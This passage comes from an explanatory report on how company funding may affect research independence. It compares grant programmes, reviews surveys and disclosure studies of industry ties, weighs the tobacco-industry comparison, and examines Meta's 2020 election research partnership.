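The records allow a rough comparison of cost per project, using the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's figures for its own grant:

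| Programme | Money | Projects | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 60 | £450,000 (about $600,000) |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | $5 million | 11 | $455,000 |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants, first phase | £4 million | 20 | £200,000 (about $270,000) |

The averages are approximate because the first two programmes give their totals only as "over" or "more than" a round number. The third average uses the planned budget, and actual awards may have been smaller. The projects also differ in length and in whether they receive computing power as well as money, so the cheapest projects aren't necessarily the best value.

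OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 Alignment Project grants of £450,000 each. If four of those projects would have received funding elsewhere, OpenAI added eight, at £700,000 each. The extra projects may also be a little weaker than average, assuming AISI first funded the projects it rated highest.

None of the three programmes, however, reports how many papers its projects have produced or how many of their methods developers have adopted. The MIT-IBM lab does report its papers, about 1,500 in total, and IBM's promised $240 million comes to $160,000 for each. An average Alignment Project grant would have to produce about four papers to match that. But the MIT-IBM papers cover all subjects, many probably had other funders too, and the $240 million excludes what member companies paid.

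## Surveys, interviews and disputes over independence

Researchers sometimes know of a project that a professor never proposed because the sponsor wouldn't like it, or a result that a company persuaded someone to withhold, so it makes sense to ask them.

### What researchers report

Sam Work interviewed 12 machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a master's dissertation at University College London. Some were at companies and others at universities. Work asked why they had chosen industry or academia and how the two affected each other.

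Many researchers who had moved to industry said they still worked on the same kinds of problem. One felt less pressure on the direction of their research than at university, where they always needed another publication. But another was going back to academia because their company's lab had turned to short-term work for clients, and a third had lost their job along with the rest of their research group. Companies can also influence academic research without a partnership. One academic said reviewers had started to complain when a paper had no experiments on Atari games, which Google DeepMind had made fashionable.

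All the interviewees in industry still cared about publishing, and a few said that a company could delay a paper but not stop it. One interviewee said that some work with very large datasets was possible only in industry. Others thought access to such data mattered less, because researchers have to prove their methods on public data anyway.

Work stresses that twelve people can't represent a field. Each interviewee could also suggest the next, so contented researchers may have referred other contented researchers. The interviews are ten years old, and most interviewees expected the boom to pass and many researchers to return to universities, which hasn't happened. The answers to Work's questions about ethics and responsibility would be the most useful here, but Work left them out of the dissertation.

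Larger surveys have covered narrower questions. Musser and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). Most didn't see computing power as their main constraint, and they were more worried about a shortage of skilled people. This counts against the argument that universities need partners mainly for their computers, but the survey predates most of the chatbot boom and covered AI research in general.

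The best-known survey on withheld results, by Blumenthal and colleagues (1997), drew responses from 2,167 life scientists at the American universities with the most federal health research funding. About 20% had delayed publishing by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included patents, protecting a scientific lead, and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. As in the German survey described earlier, delays were more common among academics with industry ties, but these academics also do more patentable research, which may explain some of the difference.

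Self-reports probably understate sponsors' influence. A professor who drifts away from a subject that sponsors dislike may sincerely believe it had become boring, and someone with a serious complaint may have signed a confidentiality agreement. Self-reports can also overstate influence, since an academic who failed to get a grant has a reason to blame the company's motives.

### What papers disclose

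Written records avoid some of these problems. The study of NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR papers from 2015 to 2019 found little difference in how often industry and academia used social-impact terms. It also found that about 20% of the papers with only academic affiliations named a company in their acknowledgments, but only three of more than 10,000 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

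An acknowledgment is limited evidence against a paper's independence, because it already tells readers about the tie and may only thank an employee for comments on a draft. Gnewuch and Ruas, who looked specifically for funders, found that companies had funded a much smaller share of papers. NeurIPS tightened its rules in 2020 and has since required authors to declare both the funding for a paper and related financial interests outside it. Rules at other AI conferences vary, and all depend on authors being candid.

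Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, apply the term "conflict of interest" broadly, to any paper on language processing with an author at a company. Such papers make up 28% of those published since 2000 and more than a third of those from 2024. These affiliations are printed on the papers, so every reader can see them, unlike other ties to companies.

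In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for undisclosed industry ties in 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed or funded each author, or whether the author had written papers with these companies' staff, within the three to five years that the journals' own rules cover.

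Readers could find a tie to a company in 20% of the articles, but public records showed one for 49%. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of the authors had any tie, and the best-connected tenth had 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

Industry ties were unusually common in articles on how people share misinformation and rare in articles on how the platforms work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that companies are steering attention from their products to their users. They accept that companies may instead be supporting people who already prefer to study users, which would again be a selection effect.

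The study's definition of a tie is broad. The most common tie was a past collaboration, possibly with staff of a company the article never discusses. But the study must also have missed a lot of company funding. When checked against the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

### The tobacco comparison

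*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' support for AI ethics research with the tobacco industry's support for medical research. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking causes lung cancer, American tobacco companies took out advertisements in over 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with health researchers. They also set up a research council that gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent scientists. Much of the resulting science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. The industry later showed a jury a list of the universities it had supported as proof of its good character.

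Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding from technology companies can improve the companies' image, give them influence over universities, shape researchers' questions, and help them find sympathetic academics. They don't claim that the companies intend this. To find out how far the money reaches, they searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from large technology companies.

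| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Those with an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Abdalla and Abdalla emphasise the last figure, but it is the same as the figure for AI professors in general, so the data don't suggest that companies single out people who write about ethics. The true share could also be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on how many of the 16 unknown cases had company funding.

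They also report that 97% of the ethics group with known records had *some* financial link, including student fellowships, internships and past jobs. The percentage is pushed up because a single link is enough to count, while a professor is recorded as having none only if their CV is fairly complete.

The two concede several objections to the comparison. Four elite universities aren't typical. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is easier to show that a cigarette killed someone than that an algorithm damaged a democracy. The proof of the tobacco industry's motives came from internal documents released in litigation, and they had nothing similar for technology companies as a whole. (They do cite a Reuters report that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some papers.)

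Tobacco companies had little to gain from research that established the dangers of smoking, whereas an AI company needs some safety research to succeed. If Askell and colleagues are right about incentives, the comparison with tobacco fits best where the harm falls on people who aren't the company's customers.

Abdalla and Abdalla want people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies, but would accept company money for research on many technical problems. Safety research includes both kinds of work, since some of it develops technical defences and some tests what a sponsor's product does to people.

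### Meta's 2020 election studies

The best-documented case of academics studying a product's harms with its maker comes from social media. In 2020 Meta (then called Facebook) and a group of outside academics began to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. The product was an algorithm that ranks posts rather than a chatbot, but the academics, like many AI safety researchers, depended on the company to change its product for them.

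The supplement to one of the project's later papers, by Pan, Kim, Xu and colleagues (2026), *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, describes how the two sides divided the work:

| Task | Who controlled it |
| --- | --- |
| Paying for the research | Meta, though the academics took no money for taking part |
| Choosing the academics | Two academic chairs, with no veto for Meta |
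| Designing the studies | Both sides, with the final say for lead academics, after Meta's legal, privacy and feasibility reviews |
| Preparing platform data | Meta, with academics checking the code |
| Running the surveys | NORC, an independent research organisation |
| Analysing the data | Both sides, though academics saw no data that identified individuals |
| Writing the papers | Lead academics; Meta could request changes only for privacy or legal reasons |

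Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor from outside the project, observed the whole process. But nine of the 19 academics on the 2026 paper declared that they had received a research grant from Meta at some point.

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments in which Facebook changed what some consenting users saw for about three months around the election. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises the results:

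| Change | Effect on what people saw | Effect on polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts first, with no ranking by algorithm | Untrustworthy content up by more than two thirds, uncivil content down by almost half | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, and less from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
| About a third less from like-minded sources | Less uncivil content and misinformation | None detected |

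The fourth paper tracked which political news 208 million American users could have seen, did see and responded to. It found that liberals and conservatives saw quite separate news, partly because of the algorithm and partly because of their own choices. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports a later experiment that had people leave the platforms for six weeks before the election. It found that this reduced political participation, mainly online. Leaving Facebook also made people less informed about general news, but may have made them less likely to believe misinformation.

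Meta and the academics described the 2023 results differently. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the results added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The two academic chairs said that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's political attitudes, and that they didn't know why (UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023)). One possible reason was that the experiments were too short. The chairs' claim is much narrower than Clegg's, since someone who has used Facebook for ten years may not change their views after three months of a different feed.

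### "Independence by permission"

Wagner sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings of the Meta 2020 US election research partnership and interviewed 41 people. He concluded that its studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the partnership was not a model for others because the academics had only "independence by permission". He explained his reasoning to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

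Meta decided what the academics could test, and it refused when some wanted to invent new versions of the feed that might reduce polarisation. The academics also never had the raw data. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and came away believing it couldn't have them. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using such data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

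Meta's researchers also suggested finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. The first headlines were therefore mostly good for Meta. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal.

None of this involved falsifying a result or blocking a paper. If the same happened in AI, a university could publish an honest study of a chatbot's safeguards without learning that the company had a more revealing test available.

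### The emergency changes

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) raised a more serious problem in September 2024. It pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment compared a feed that put the newest posts first with the ordinary algorithmic feed, but the emergency changes affected the ordinary feed for much of that time. The paper reporting the experiment didn't mention them.

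Using a different dataset, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day and stayed low until March 2021. They argued that the changes could explain a "considerable portion" of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

A rough calculation shows how much. The original paper found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed, so for every 100 such items in the newest-first feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. The experiment lasted 91 days, and 51 of them were on or after election day. If the changes cut untrustworthy content by 24% on those days and didn't affect the newest-first feed, the usual algorithm would have shown about 68 items. Its advantage would then be 32% instead of 41%. The algorithm would still have helped, but by less. (The true effect could be larger, because false claims may have surged after the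 election, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.)

The original team replied that their results applied only to the algorithm in use at the time and that their overall conclusions stood. They said they had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the changes. Wagner told the editor that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much (Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*). If that is right, Meta disclosed the changes, but nobody made sure that the paper's readers knew about them.

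Krause and colleagues wrote in *PNAS* that projects like this one let companies control how researchers code their variables. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly disagreed, though they share the worry about companies' power over data. The *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that academics' findings are harder to replicate when they rely on a platform's own classifiers. The project's own documents partly support both sides. Academics had the final say over the analysis plans, but some measures, such as predictions of users' political leanings, came from tools Meta had built for its own purposes.

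Some critics have accused the project of being too favorable to Meta, but a 2023 letter in *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, argued that the paper on political news had attributed more segregation to the algorithm than the evidence supported.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The Meta team registered its plans before analysing the data, which makes it harder to drop a hypothesis that turns out badly. Some evidence from medicine suggests that this works. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Researchers began to register such trials in advance in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. The drop is striking, though other things changed too, such as the quality of the standard treatments.

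But registration binds only the researchers. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, so a company that knows it is under study could improve its product until the study ends. An AI company could do this even more easily by adding a filter to its chatbot. A contract could require the company to leave the tested version unchanged, or to give the academics a dated list of every change.

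Meta seems to have honored the right to publish. The paper on political news came out even though it was unflattering to the company, and for the 2026 paper, Meta's reviewers asked only for clearer wording on how the company disables and deletes accounts. But publication was slow. According to Iyer, the team planned 17 papers and had published six by May 2025, after another presidential election had passed.

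Giving people outside the partnership access to data has the most direct evidence in its favour. Bagchi and colleagues could measure the effect of the emergency changes because they had a separate set of Facebook data, and Meta had no right to review their paper. But the data came from Meta, which had not updated them since 2022.

Disclosure is easy, but it can fail badly when nobody checks it, as with the 42% of "no competing interests" articles that had ties. Psychologists have also found that disclosing a conflict of interest may make people feel freer to exaggerate, and that listeners don't discount their advice enough. An observer like Wagner can report things that disclosure forms don't cover, such as the experiments that Meta refused to run, but he had no power to make Meta run them.

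Researchers can sometimes experiment on a platform without the company's cooperation. In 2025, for example, a team used a browser extension to rerank posts on X and found that this changed how people felt about the opposing party. The experiment tested a new kind of feed, something Meta had refused to let the academics on its own project do. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) describes a commentary on the experiment co-written by Joshua Tucker, one of the two chairs of the Meta project.
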